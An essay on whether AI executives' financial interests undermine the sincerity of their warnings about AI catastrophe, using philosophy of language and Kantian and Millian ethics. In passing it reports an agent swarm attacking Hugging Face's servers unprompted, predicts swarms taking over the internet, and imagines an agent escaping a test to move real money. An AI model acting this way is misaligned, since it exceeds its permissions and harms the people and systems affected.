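# Whether self-interested motives undermine the candor of AI executives' risk warnings

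## What have AI executives warned of, and what could they gain by it?

The heads of several leading artificial intelligence companies say publicly that the systems they build could cause a catastrophe, and some say it could include human extinction. Critics reply that the companies profit from saying so. A *risk warning* here is a public statement by an AI executive that AI, including the executive's own products, could cause catastrophic harm. The two sides disagree about whether listeners can treat such a statement as honest when the speaker stands to gain from it.

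### The warnings

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at Anthropic (the maker of Claude), resigned in a post on X. He accused Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superhuman systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

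Four days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable, though he did not propose a halt. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The second was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the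 same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

His competitors mostly agreed, though briefly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right." Outlook India noted that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk named no policy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the essay pointed towards the right path, though Outlook India reported that his company was not backing a slowdown.

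Later that month the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain, in a report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. The reporter suggested that they might have political goals ahead of the American midterm elections, and that they and their investors could make money from selling shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training its most advanced models.

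Both the fear and the suspicion are older than that autumn. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, long before anyone had an AI company to promote. Such fears also formed part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, as the writer Richard Seymour recalls in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The present run of public warnings dates from 2023. In March of that year Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, among others, signed an open letter that spoke of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked for an immediate moratorium on more powerful systems. In May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei testified to the US Senate in July, and he writes that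 advocacy of this kind has brought Anthropic accusations of hype, "doomerism" and *regulatory capture*, which means that rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. (He thinks, incidentally, that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the danger.)

The money at stake has since grown considerably. In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay which warned, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage without quick intervention. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #86*, put the proceeds at more than $81 billion and the initial valuation at $1.5 trillion, the largest such offering on record. Eleven days later Amodei published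 a second essay. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, causing what Amodei called "costly delays".

### The alleged gains

The oldest allegation is that the warnings advertise the product. Anything able to destroy humanity must be extremely capable, so a warning about the danger also implies that the product is good, and it comes from someone who appears to be admitting a fault. Seymour makes this charge, borrowing the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. The fullest version comes from Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy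 sales pitch* that AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, so the companies' bets pay off only if people use AI in every part of their working and private lives. He argues that people will do that only if the technology seems good enough, and an AI that could end civilisation would seem able to handle everyday tasks such as answering email. The warnings also bring free publicity. *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, told a conference in New Delhi on 22 October that the fears had been "great PR".

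A second group of critics focuses on investors rather than customers. Ng says that claiming to be able to wipe out humanity works as a tactic for persuading investors "that maybe your technology is really powerful". Harrison Rolfes, a senior research analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the share sales and the elections. The technology critic Paris Marx makes a similar allegation in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of stock market debuts.

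Two days before Amodei's September essay, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported that the prospect of apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish". An opinion piece in Singapore's Business Times, *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), offers a reason. Shareholders keep the profits of a very powerful technology if the fears are overblown, but if the fears are right, everyone loses everything, whether or not they bought shares. An investor who cares only about returns can therefore ignore the catastrophe when deciding whether to buy, and take from the warning only that the technology is powerful. A warning could help a share sale in this way, but that is not evidence that anyone planned one around the other. Outlook India noted that Anthropic had already filed confidentially for its offering, but found nothing to show that Amodei had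 timed his essay to it.

Ng's third allegation (after publicity and investment) is that companies that have spent billions of dollars on training want governments to stop competitors from giving away comparable *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Fear helps these companies because a regulator who believes that a model could end the world is unlikely to let the public download it. Milder rules could also hold back smaller competitors, since a start-up may be unable to afford an audit that costs a trillion-dollar company almost nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei himself favours rules that include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

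Rolfes describes a barrier to competition that needs no legislation. If the largest companies come to look like the safest bet, investors prefer them, and so do suppliers of computing power such as Nvidia and Google. Smaller firms then run short of money and chips. He calls the result "a wall or a moat" and says the companies use safety to justify it.

Some critics say the warnings distract from problems that AI is already causing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk had once again displaced present safety problems, such as military systems that already kill people. The same AP report listed the environmental effects of data centres, mass surveillance and hacking incidents among the subjects that companies would rather avoid. Seymour and Marx both hold that the harm AI companies are doing now deserves the attention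 that extinction gets. Ng adds that a business has an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it" because the phrase shifts responsibility from the people who run a system to the system itself.

Some of the alleged gains are not directly financial. A warning can build a reputation for responsibility, and Quartz read Amodei's January essay as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement". Such a reputation also helps with recruitment. Amodei writes that many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He is describing practices rather than warnings, and he offers the story as proof that good conduct spreads through an industry. Another alleged gain is political influence. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (2026), Charles Wilcox, writing for the conservative outlet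 The Blaze, alleges that Anthropic has spent years amplifying fear in Washington to shape the industry's rules in its own interests.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the charges of hype, distraction and capture against the companies. Some critics, such as the evaluator Conrad Stosz and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, care less about the motive than about whether the companies' proposals would achieve anything. People who play down the danger also have interests. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told a Berlin conference in October that the warnings were "cheap" and "made up". Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and a slower race would presumably mean fewer orders.

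### Four questions about one warning

In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Serazio quotes the line and answers that a statement can be both a warning and an advertisement. The risk and the reward from a trillion-dollar share sale can both be real. Writing in the Indian outlet Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) similarly argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should* that the bosses may be trying to fool the public and that AI may still kill people.

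Serazio has not really contradicted Coxon, though, because Coxon was talking about what AI developers believe, while Serazio was talking about the effect their words have in the market, "intentional or not".

Mara Lind runs a company that sells AI agents to banks. In March she tells a committee of legislators that systems like hers have a one-in-ten chance of killing most of humanity within ten years, and she asks for a law on safety testing. In June her company will sell shares to the public for the first time.

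Whether the warning is true depends on what AI systems will be able to do, how people will use them and which safeguards will hold, not on Lind's shareholding. She gave a probability, and it is hard to establish whether the evidence supports a figure near one in ten. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, told the BBC that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

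*Sincerity* means saying what one believes. If Lind privately puts the chance at about one in ten, she spoke sincerely, even if she is badly wrong. She spoke insincerely if she privately puts it at one in a million, and that would still be true if one in ten later proved to be the better estimate.

A *motive* is the consideration that moves someone to speak, which is separate from what they say and whether they believe it. Lind may want the committee to pass a law that saves lives, or she may want buyers for her shares in June. She may well want both, in which case her motives are mixed. Gaining from a warning also doesn't make the gain a motive. If the hearing lifts the share price but Lind never thought about the price, she profited from the warning, but profit wasn't her reason for giving it.

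*Does she tell the committee everything it needs in order to judge?* Suppose that in February one of her company's AI agents broke out of a test and moved money between real accounts, and she doesn't mention it. Everything she says may be true and sincere, but the legislators will still misjudge how well her company controls its products. She lacks *candor*, which means being sincere and also volunteering what the listener needs to judge the matter, including facts that count against the speaker. This definition doesn't settle whether she should also have volunteered the June share sale.

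Lind's motive, sincerity and candor can combine in almost any way. If she cared only about her shares, she might still believe every word of her warning and hand the committee the February test report, which would make her greedy, sincere and forthcoming about the risk. If she cared only about saving lives, she might hide the report for fear of causing a panic, making her less candid despite her better motive. The only constraint is that candor requires sincerity, so if she lied about her estimate, she would not be candid, however many documents she handed over.

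Much of the argument in 2026 mixes questions of truth, motive and candor. Ng addresses truth when he calls the claim of extinction ridiculous because technology "just doesn't work that way", but he also addresses motive by explaining why companies make the claim. Seymour rejects the theory behind the warnings as fantasy but does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Rolfes discusses only motive. Shoker comes closest to addressing candor, since she objects to what the warnings leave out. Huang's "made up" could mean only that the danger is unreal, or also that the people describing it know it is unreal.

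## Can a warning made for gain be sincere?

Philosophers disagree about what sincerity requires, but none of the main accounts requires the speaker to have nothing to gain. In everyday speech, though, people often treat a selfish motive as a kind of insincerity. If a tailor tells a customer that a jacket suits him, and believes it, the customer may still call the compliment insincere because the tailor wants the sale. Lind would be insincere by the same standard, because her shares go on sale in June.

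### What a sincere speaker must believe

The plainest account of sincerity comes from the philosophy of language. John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* sorts the things people do by speaking, such as stating, asking and promising, partly by the state of mind each expresses. Stating that it is raining expresses the belief that it is, asking a favour expresses a wish, and promising expresses an intention. A liar also expresses a belief, but one he doesn't hold. This is why nobody can comfortably say "I state that it is raining but I do not believe it". Searle calls the expressed state the *sincerity condition* of the act, and a speaker meets the condition simply by being in that state.

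Lind does two of these things before the committee when she states a probability and asks for a law. Her statement is sincere if she believes it, and her request is sincere if she wants the law. An executive who believed her own warning but hoped the bill would fail would be sincere in the warning and insincere in the request. Lind's request is sincere whether she wants the law because she thinks testing will save lives or because she thinks its cost will ruin her smaller rivals.

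Searle lists at least twelve ways in which speech acts differ, including how an utterance bears on the interests of the speaker and the hearer. A boast, for instance, is a statement that also concerns the speaker's own interest. But he lists this feature separately from the state of mind that the speaker expresses, and boasts are often sincere, since people who brag about a new car usually do believe they own it. If Seymour and Serazio are right that a warning about AI advertises the product, then the warning is partly a boast, and it is still insincere only if the speaker doesn't believe it. Searle also separates the point of a statement, which is to commit the speaker to its truth, from the effects that the speaker hopes it will have on listeners, which would include a higher share price.

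The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Truth and truthfulness* (2002) that respect for the truth takes two virtues. People with Sincerity say what they believe, and people with Accuracy take care that what they believe is true. Lind might have one and lack the other. She could faithfully report a belief she picked up from a podcast, or she could study the evidence for years and then tell the committee something other than what she concluded. The prospect of money could damage her Accuracy, most obviously through self-deception, but it would not follow that she was saying something she didn't believe.

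Williams also explained why motives seem so important here, and Moran (2005) draws out his explanation in *Problems of Sincerity*. People naturally answer a question by saying what they think, and they need a special motive only to say something else. Those who suspect a lie therefore look for a motive, and they mistake finding one for finding the lie, even though an honest speaker may have exactly the same motive.

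Moran, an American philosopher, doubts that insincere speech has to be deceitful. A student in an oral examination may set out the causes of the American Civil War as the lecturer presented them, while privately thinking that the lectures played down slavery. He doesn't believe what he says, but he isn't trying to mislead his teacher about the war or about himself. A speaker's belief also matters little when he takes a class through a proof, since the students can check each step. It matters when one person *tells* another something and asks to be believed. Readers of Amodei's September essay can look into the attack on Hugging Face without caring what Amodei thinks. They have to rely much more on his word for his forecast of a far more destructive swarm, so his sincerity matters more there.

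### Answering for a warning

Moran argues that sincerity matters not only because it shows listeners the speaker's mind. People want an apology even from someone whose face already shows remorse. In apologising, a person owns up to the remorse and addresses it to somebody. Similarly, a speaker who tells somebody something takes responsibility for giving them a reason to believe it, and for explaining and justifying the claim if they ask.

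If a hacker published Lind's diary, with an entry in which she puts the chance at one in ten, the legislators would know what she believes, perhaps more reliably than from her testimony. But she wrote the entry for herself and owes nobody an explanation of it. Once she says the same thing to the committee, its members can ask what she means by "most of humanity" and how she arrived at the figure, and she ought to have an answer.

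This account of sincerity doesn't require a pure motive. A surveyor who charges a fee for reporting dry rot is at least as answerable for the report as a neighbour who mentions the rot for free. Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, objects that Moran is too optimistic. Sincerity doesn't guarantee that listeners can find out how committed a speaker is to her words, so her assurance alone is weak support. That is a fair point about relying on an executive's word, but it concerns what the listener can know. Lind could be entirely sincere and still be unable to prove it to a sceptical legislator.

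Moran also borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the expression a person *gives* and the expression he *gives off*. Lind gives the committee her belief about the risk. She may also give off pride in her engineers or an awareness that investors are listening. The legislators can draw their own conclusions from what she gives off, but she has vouched only for her claim about the risk. Much of Serazio's case concerns what the warnings give off. An advertising effect that occurs whatever the speaker intends can't show whether the speaker believes the warning.

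### Speakers of two minds

Some speakers don't quite know what they believe. *Dario Amodei's full picture*, an AI Corner newsletter article about a 2026 documentary, reports that Amodei puts the odds of civilisation's collapse at 10 to 25 percent "and builds harder anyway". A critic may conclude that he can't really believe it. The critic may suspect the same of Lind if she testifies with complete conviction on Tuesday and approves the training of a larger model on Wednesday without hesitation.

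On Moran's view, a speaker is sincere when she says what she *takes herself* to believe, which may differ from what she actually believes. Suppose a man has repressed the belief that he is a coward. If he calls himself a coward for some purpose of his own, he is insincere, even though he believes it. He would be sincere in calling himself brave, though wrong about himself.

Stokke reaches a similar result in *Lying and Insincerity*. He argues that insincerity is shallow, meaning that it depends on the speaker's conscious attitudes and not on deeper motivations. He applies the same kind of test to lying. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a speaker who says what she thinks is false can be lying even if it turns out to be true. On this view, Lind is sincere if her testimony matches what she consciously thinks, even if she has an unconscious doubt or an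 unconscious wish to be rich.

Unnsteinsson takes the opposing view in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, arguing that implicit or unconscious states can determine what a speaker means, and therefore what it would take for her to be sincere. If he is right, Lind's lack of worry on Wednesday might be evidence of an implicit attitude that made her Tuesday testimony insincere, even though she didn't feel dishonest giving it. Sincerity would then be harder to check, but it would still depend on her attitude to the danger rather than her hopes for the share price.

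Her behaviour on Wednesday is weak evidence that she doesn't believe her warning. She may think that a rival would train the model if she didn't, or that the benefits justify the risk. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20 percent, expected AI to turn out well but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, and said he would at least like to be alive to see it. Many people would find that reckless, but it doesn't suggest that he was pretending about the risk.

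Philosophers have not settled on one definition of insincerity. In *The trouble with being sincere*, Chan and Kahane (2011) report persuasive counterexamples to the simple rule that a speaker is insincere exactly when she doesn't believe what she asserts. The alternatives they list include defining insincerity as her not expressing her belief, not believing that she believes the claim, and not assenting to it. All of these definitions concern her attitude to the claim itself.

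An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that sincerity can depend on a speaker's purpose. A notorious exaggerator says that Lisa danced with every man at the party, expecting his friend to conclude, correctly, that she danced with many of them. He doesn't believe his own words, yet he is sincere in trying to pass on a truth. A speaker can also mislead someone with words she believes, which raises the question of whether misleading is as bad as lying. In both cases, the purpose that matters is what the speaker wants the listener to believe. A wish to make money is a different purpose, and it can accompany an attempt either to inform people or to fool them.

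### Adding the profit

Suppose that before anyone proposes a share sale, Lind thinks the chance is about one in ten, is aware that she thinks so, and is ready to answer questions about it. If she testified then, she would meet Searle's, Moran's and Stokke's conditions for sincerity. Her board then decides to sell shares in June, and she begins to hope that her testimony will raise the price. She still holds the same belief about the danger and is still aware of it. She gives the testimony she would have given before and can defend it equally well. The hope of profit gives her another reason to speak, but she still meets the conditions for sincerity.

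The money could have changed her estimate. If she persuaded herself to raise it from one in fifty to one in ten while her bankers prepared the sale, her warning would be poorly founded. She would still believe it when she gave it, and the fault would lie in what Williams calls Accuracy.

The table shows four executives who all tell the committee that the chance is one in ten.

| | Gains by the warning | Gains nothing |
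|---|---|---|
| Believes the chance is about one in ten | Lind's company sells shares in June, and her testimony raises the price. She is sincere. | Dunne gave her shares away years ago, and her testimony loses her company a contract. She is sincere. |
| Believes the chance is close to zero | Castell repeats the figure because it impresses the banks that buy his AI agents. He is insincere. | Roth has retired and owns no shares. He repeats the figure to frighten legislators into paying for research he admires. He is insincere. |

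Lind and Dunne differ only in what they gain, and both are sincere. Castell gains, like Lind, but is insincere. A listener who looked for profit would suspect Lind and miss Roth, who has nothing to sell and is lying for a cause he thinks good. Roth might try to justify his lie. According to a review of Williams's book, also in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, most people would accept at least some useful deceptions, such as a doctor's lie to a dying child. But even a good justification would not make Roth's warning sincere.

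The table sorts the executives by what they gain, but sorting them by motive would give the same verdicts. (If Lind testified purely for the money she might get no moral credit for it, any more than Kant's shopkeeper does for dealing fairly because it is good for trade.)

A speaker's motive affects whether a statement is sincere when the statement is about that motive. If Lind tells the committee that she has come only because she fears for her children, while thinking mostly about June, that statement is insincere whatever she believes about AI. Amodei made claims about his own motives in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he was accused of thinking that only he can build AI safely and therefore wanting to control the whole industry, and he called this the "most outrageous lie" he had ever heard. He attributed the strength of his reaction to his father's death in 2006 from an illness whose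 cure rate rose from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent within three or four years. He said this taught him how urgent such problems are. A reader might doubt this account of his motives, but that would not show whether he believes that AI is dangerous.

### When the truth stops mattering

Critics have a better case against a speaker who doesn't care whether her warning is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On bullshit* (1988), calls such a speaker a bullshitter. Frankfurt argues that a liar has to pay attention to the truth, since he must think he knows it in order to steer people away from it. A bullshitter chooses his words to suit his purpose without regard to the truth, and he hides that indifference from his audience.

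Bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is objectionable because of how it was made. So a bullshitting executive might tell the committee "one in ten" and be right. She might even believe it, in the sense that she would give an old friend the same answer with nothing at stake. She would then meet Searle's condition by luck, because that belief played no part in her decision to say it.

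Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers at length. The orator wants the audience to think he is a patriot, and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history. An executive could likewise warn about extinction to seem responsible. Frankfurt finds classic examples of bullshit in advertising, public relations and politics, and the critics of 2026 put the AI warnings in much the same category. Frankfurt adds that dedicated craftsmen can produce bullshit, using market research and opinion polling to get every word right, so a long essay or polished testimony doesn't prove that its author cares about the truth.

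A speaker decides both whether to speak and what to say. Lind may well be speaking only because of the share sale, but she says "one in ten" because that is what she thinks. A bullshitter bases both decisions on the share sale. Motive matters in the bullshitter's case because what a speaker says should depend on what they believe.

In March the two would sound identical. If, say, new research in May convinced them both that the safeguards worked and the chance was really one in a hundred, the sincere executive would revise her figure or drop the warning, and lose some useful publicity just before the sale, while the bullshitter would keep saying "one in ten" because audiences liked it. If the research had instead convinced them that the chance was one in two, the sincere executive would stop saying "one in ten" even if her bankers feared that the higher figure would scare off buyers. The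 bullshitter would have no reason to change a figure that audiences liked. Questions might expose the bullshitter sooner, since she chose the figure for its effect on audiences and has no other grounds to offer, though a clever bullshitter would have prepared some.

A person can bullshit about risk without being greedy. A campaigner with no financial stake is bullshitting if they say "one in ten" because it will get a good law passed, and would have said "one in three" if that had worked better. Reassurances can be bullshit too, as when an executive tells customers that the danger is imaginary because nervous customers buy less, and has never wondered whether that's true.

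On this account, the suspicious customer in the tailor's shop is right to object if the tailor would have praised any jacket. Stokke treats bullshitting as distinct from lying and other kinds of insincerity, so a critic who dismisses a warning as marketing could be right even if nobody lied. But the critic has to show that the speaker's beliefs did not limit what she was willing to say. A list of what AI companies stand to gain, such as Ng's or Rolfes's, doesn't show that, because a sincere executive would stand to gain the same things.

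An executive's sincerity may also change over her career. Frankfurt thought that people who bullshit too much can lose the habit of paying attention to how things are. An executive might work out her risk estimate carefully and mean it the first time she gives it, but by the fiftieth interview she may be repeating it without considering whether it is still true.

### What does "25 percent" commit a speaker to?

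Interviewers often ask AI executives for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Axios reports that when Amodei was asked on stage in Washington in September 2025, he said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well". In 2023 he told Fortune that he guessed things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong.

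An executive can sincerely give a figure like these even though nobody can measure the quantity. Searle allows for degrees of both belief and commitment, so a speaker may make the same claim with different force by starting with "I guess" or "I solemnly swear". In 2023, Amodei qualified his number with "maybe" and "my guess", telling listeners not to rely on it too heavily.

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 to 25 percent is reporting her confidence, which can be compared with the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn of a hundred balls. She thinks disaster is more likely than drawing a red ball if fewer than ten are red, and less likely if more than twenty-five are. Between ten and twenty-five, she has no settled view about which is more likely. The range is wide, running from odds of nine to one against disaster at the bottom to only three to one against at the top.

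Lind's range of 10 to 25 percent is insincere if she privately believes the chance is 2 percent. It is also insincere if she believes the chance is 50 percent and is keeping the figure low to avoid alarming investors, a possibility that people who suspect the companies of hype tend to forget. A less obvious failure is false precision. If Lind can honestly say only that the chance is between 1 and 60 percent, she claims knowledge she doesn't have when she says "10 to 25."

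Frankfurt tells a story about Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. She had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and replied that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Pascal wasn't lying, since she did feel terrible. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein objected that her description was far more specific than anything she knew, and that she hadn't considered whether it was correct. Frankfurt concedes that this reaction was absurdly intolerant of a harmless figure of speech. But a probability an executive gives a legislature is different, because the legislators may use it.

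He also thought that bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk about things they don't know. Asking an executive for a p(doom) comes close to that, if Hinton's doubts about such estimates are right. An executive can still answer honestly by reporting a vague belief as vague. Axios reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". An answer like this is less quotable than a percentage, but it may better reflect the beliefs of someone who has no settled estimate.

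Amodei's figures are hard to compare. In 2023 he gave the chance that things would "go wrong", and in 2025 the chance that they would go "really, really badly", while the newsletter on the 2026 documentary describes the risk as collapse. None of the three figures has a time frame, whereas Hubinger's covered a decade. Other warnings are conditional. The January 2026 essay, as Axios summarised it, described the danger if nobody intervenes, and Amodei could consistently put the overall chance lower if he expected somebody to intervene. So the move from "10% or 20%" to 25 percent may reflect a change of mind, a different question or the same rough feeling on another day. The 2025 split leaves no room for a middling outcome, which suggests a rough feeling. That is a reason not to rely much on the exact number, but it is no sign that he doubts the risk is serious.

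Vagueness does let the profit motive influence a warning in a way that the table of four executives leaves out. If any figure from 5 to 25 percent feels honest to Lind, she can say "25" to the legislators, whom she wants to alarm, and "5" to a bank that is thinking of buying her agents. Neither figure conflicts with what she consciously thinks, so on Stokke's view she may count as sincere both times. Yet she is picking each number within that range for its effect, as a bullshitter would. She could avoid this by giving both audiences the whole range.

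## Does a profitable warning earn moral credit?

Legislators who accept that Lind is sincere may still see nothing to admire in her. She is frightened of the disaster she describes, but she also expects her testimony to add $20 million to the value of her shares. Philosophers use the term *moral worth* for the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing, given why she did it. Lind's warning can have moral worth only if giving it was right, so this section assumes that the chance of disaster is about one in ten, that she says so, and that the committee needs to know.

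### A shopkeeper and a rescuer

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because overcharging customers who don't know what things cost would be bad for trade. Kant grants that the customers are "honestly served" but gives the shopkeeper no moral credit, because he acted only *in conformity with duty*, doing what duty requires for some other reason. For Kant, only acting *from duty*, or doing what is right because it is right, has moral worth. The American philosopher David Velleman, in *Kant's Groundwork*, contrasts this shopkeeper with one who would like to shortchange his customers but earns moral credit because he refrains solely on the grounds that cheating is wrong.

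If Lind cared only about the June sale, she would be in the first shopkeeper's position. But she is also afraid, and Kant would not count her fear as a moral motive either. He observes that most people take anxious care of their own lives because they want to live, and he sees no moral worth in that. He would treat fear for other people the same way. He imagines a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy, and says that such conduct deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". If grief then kills the man's sympathy, and he makes himself help anyway because he ought to, his help has moral worth for the first time. By this standard, Lind earns credit only if she testifies because she owes the legislators a warning. Kant would find no moral worth in AI executives' warnings whether they came from greed, as critics think, or from love for humanity, as admirers think.

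Kant is this severe because a motive that has nothing to do with an act's being right will often lead to wrong acts as well. When such a motive does produce the right act, he calls the match "contingent and precarious". In his example of truthfulness, someone who tells the truth from duty already knows what to do, while someone who does so to avoid the awkward consequences of lying must work out those consequences every time, and will sometimes find that a lie serves them better. If Lind tells the truth for the sake of her shares, she has to judge each time how it will affect their price.

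John Stuart Mill thought that people who worry about motives in this way are judging the person rather than the act. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, he argues that someone who saves another person from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. His motive affects only what others should think of him. Mill guesses that 99 percent of our actions come from motives other than duty, and he doesn't object as long as duty doesn't forbid them. He would say that Lind did right by testifying, though he might think less of her if he learned about the $20 million.

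The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected that a tyrant might pull his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him, and that nobody would call this rescue morally right. Mill replied in a footnote to *Utilitarianism* that Davies had confused motive with intention. An intention is what a person wills to do, and a motive is the feeling that makes him will it. The tyrant intends torture, and the rescue is only his first step towards it, so his act is different from that of a man who rescues someone in the hope of payment.

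Mill's reply helps sort the charges against AI executives. Suppose Lind wants a law on safety testing and is glad that asking for one will also make her rich. Her motives are mixed, but she intends what the committee thinks she intends. Suppose instead that she has quietly drafted an exemption for her own company and plans to skip the tests while the law ruins her smaller rivals. Then her warning is the first step in a plan of regulatory capture, and Mill could condemn the plan as well as her character, even if she believes everything she said about the danger. Evidence of such a plan would therefore be much more damaging to an executive than evidence that her shares went up, although critics often present the two together.

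Mill and Kant disagree less than the two examples suggest. Van Zyl (2009), in *Accidental Rightness*, points out that both think an act can be right whatever the agent's motive. Some virtue ethicists, who start from the character of a good person, disagree, including Michael Slote and Rosalind Hursthouse, who hold that motive also matters in assessing the act. One of Van Zyl's cases is a show-off who saves a choking man. Even someone who hesitates to call this a right act would hardly wish the show-off had stayed in his seat. Similarly, a critic who despises Lind's motives has no reason to wish she had kept a true and useful warning to herself.

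### When either motive would have been enough

Richard Henson argued in *What Kant might have said* (1979) that Kant seems not to have noticed that a dutiful act can be *overdetermined*. An act is overdetermined when the agent has more than one motive for it and each would have been enough alone.

Suppose that testifying costs Lind $1 million in lawyers' fees and lost time. She thinks she ought to warn the committee and would give up as much as $5 million to do it. Either her sense of duty or the $20 million would have been enough on its own to make her testify. Harker runs a similar company and faces the same costs and the same gain. He also believes that the chance is one in ten and that he ought to say so, but he would give up at most $200,000 to do so. He testifies too, but he wouldn't have done so without the share sale.

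Henson distinguished two things Kant could have meant by moral worth. The first resembles a battle citation, which honours a soldier for winning a hard fight. In this sense, duty must prevail without help from other motives, so neither Lind nor Harker qualifies. The second resembles a fitness report, which records whether a soldier is up to the job. This sense requires only that duty was present and would have produced the right act by itself, so Lind qualifies and Harker doesn't. Henson found the first idea in the *Groundwork* and the second in Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*.

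Comparing moral worth to a military citation makes Kant's strictness easier to accept. An army can award medals for courage without wishing for more battles. Henson thought Kant could likewise reserve moral worth for people who act from duty alone without claiming that it is better overall to have no other reason for doing the right thing. So nobody has to hope that executives will be ruined by their warnings about AI in order to earn more moral credit.

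Barbara Herman, an American philosopher known for her work on Kant, replied in 1981 that the fitness report sets too low a standard for moral credit. A person might have a sense of duty strong enough to produce the right act and still do right only because her circumstances happened to suit her. Lind's conscience, which can outweigh $5 million, is enough when no money is at stake, but she would stay silent for $20 million. Herman thought a moral motive must give the agent an interest in whether her act is right, so that she does not do right by accident.

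The shopkeeper has no such interest, since he would cheat if he could do it safely. Herman argued that the sympathetic person lacks it too. Such a person might rush to help a stranger struggling with a heavy box outside an art museum, only to find that the stranger is a thief. Sympathy could mislead Lind in a similar way. She might go to the committee because she fears for people, but also bury the February test report because it would upset them.

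This argument is weaker than it looks, because a sense of duty can go wrong too. People have done dreadful things because they believed they ought to, and if Lind thought it her duty to keep the public calm, she would bury the report with a clear conscience. A follower of David Hume, the Scottish philosopher who treated benevolence as the central virtue, could add that feeling for others helps people find out what is right. Someone who feels for the stranger with the box may also feel for the museum. The best answer on Herman's behalf is probably that people who care about doing right will at least try to learn what it is. Lind would then ask whether the legislators needed the report, and not just how it would make them feel.

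On Herman's reading of Kant, Lind can keep wanting money, because duty often works as a *limiting condition*. A person wants something, considers whether pursuing it would be wrong, and goes ahead only if it wouldn't. Lind may go to the hearing partly to help her share price, but her sense of duty limits what she will say there. When a banker suggests that "one in five" would get better headlines, she refuses because she doesn't believe that figure.

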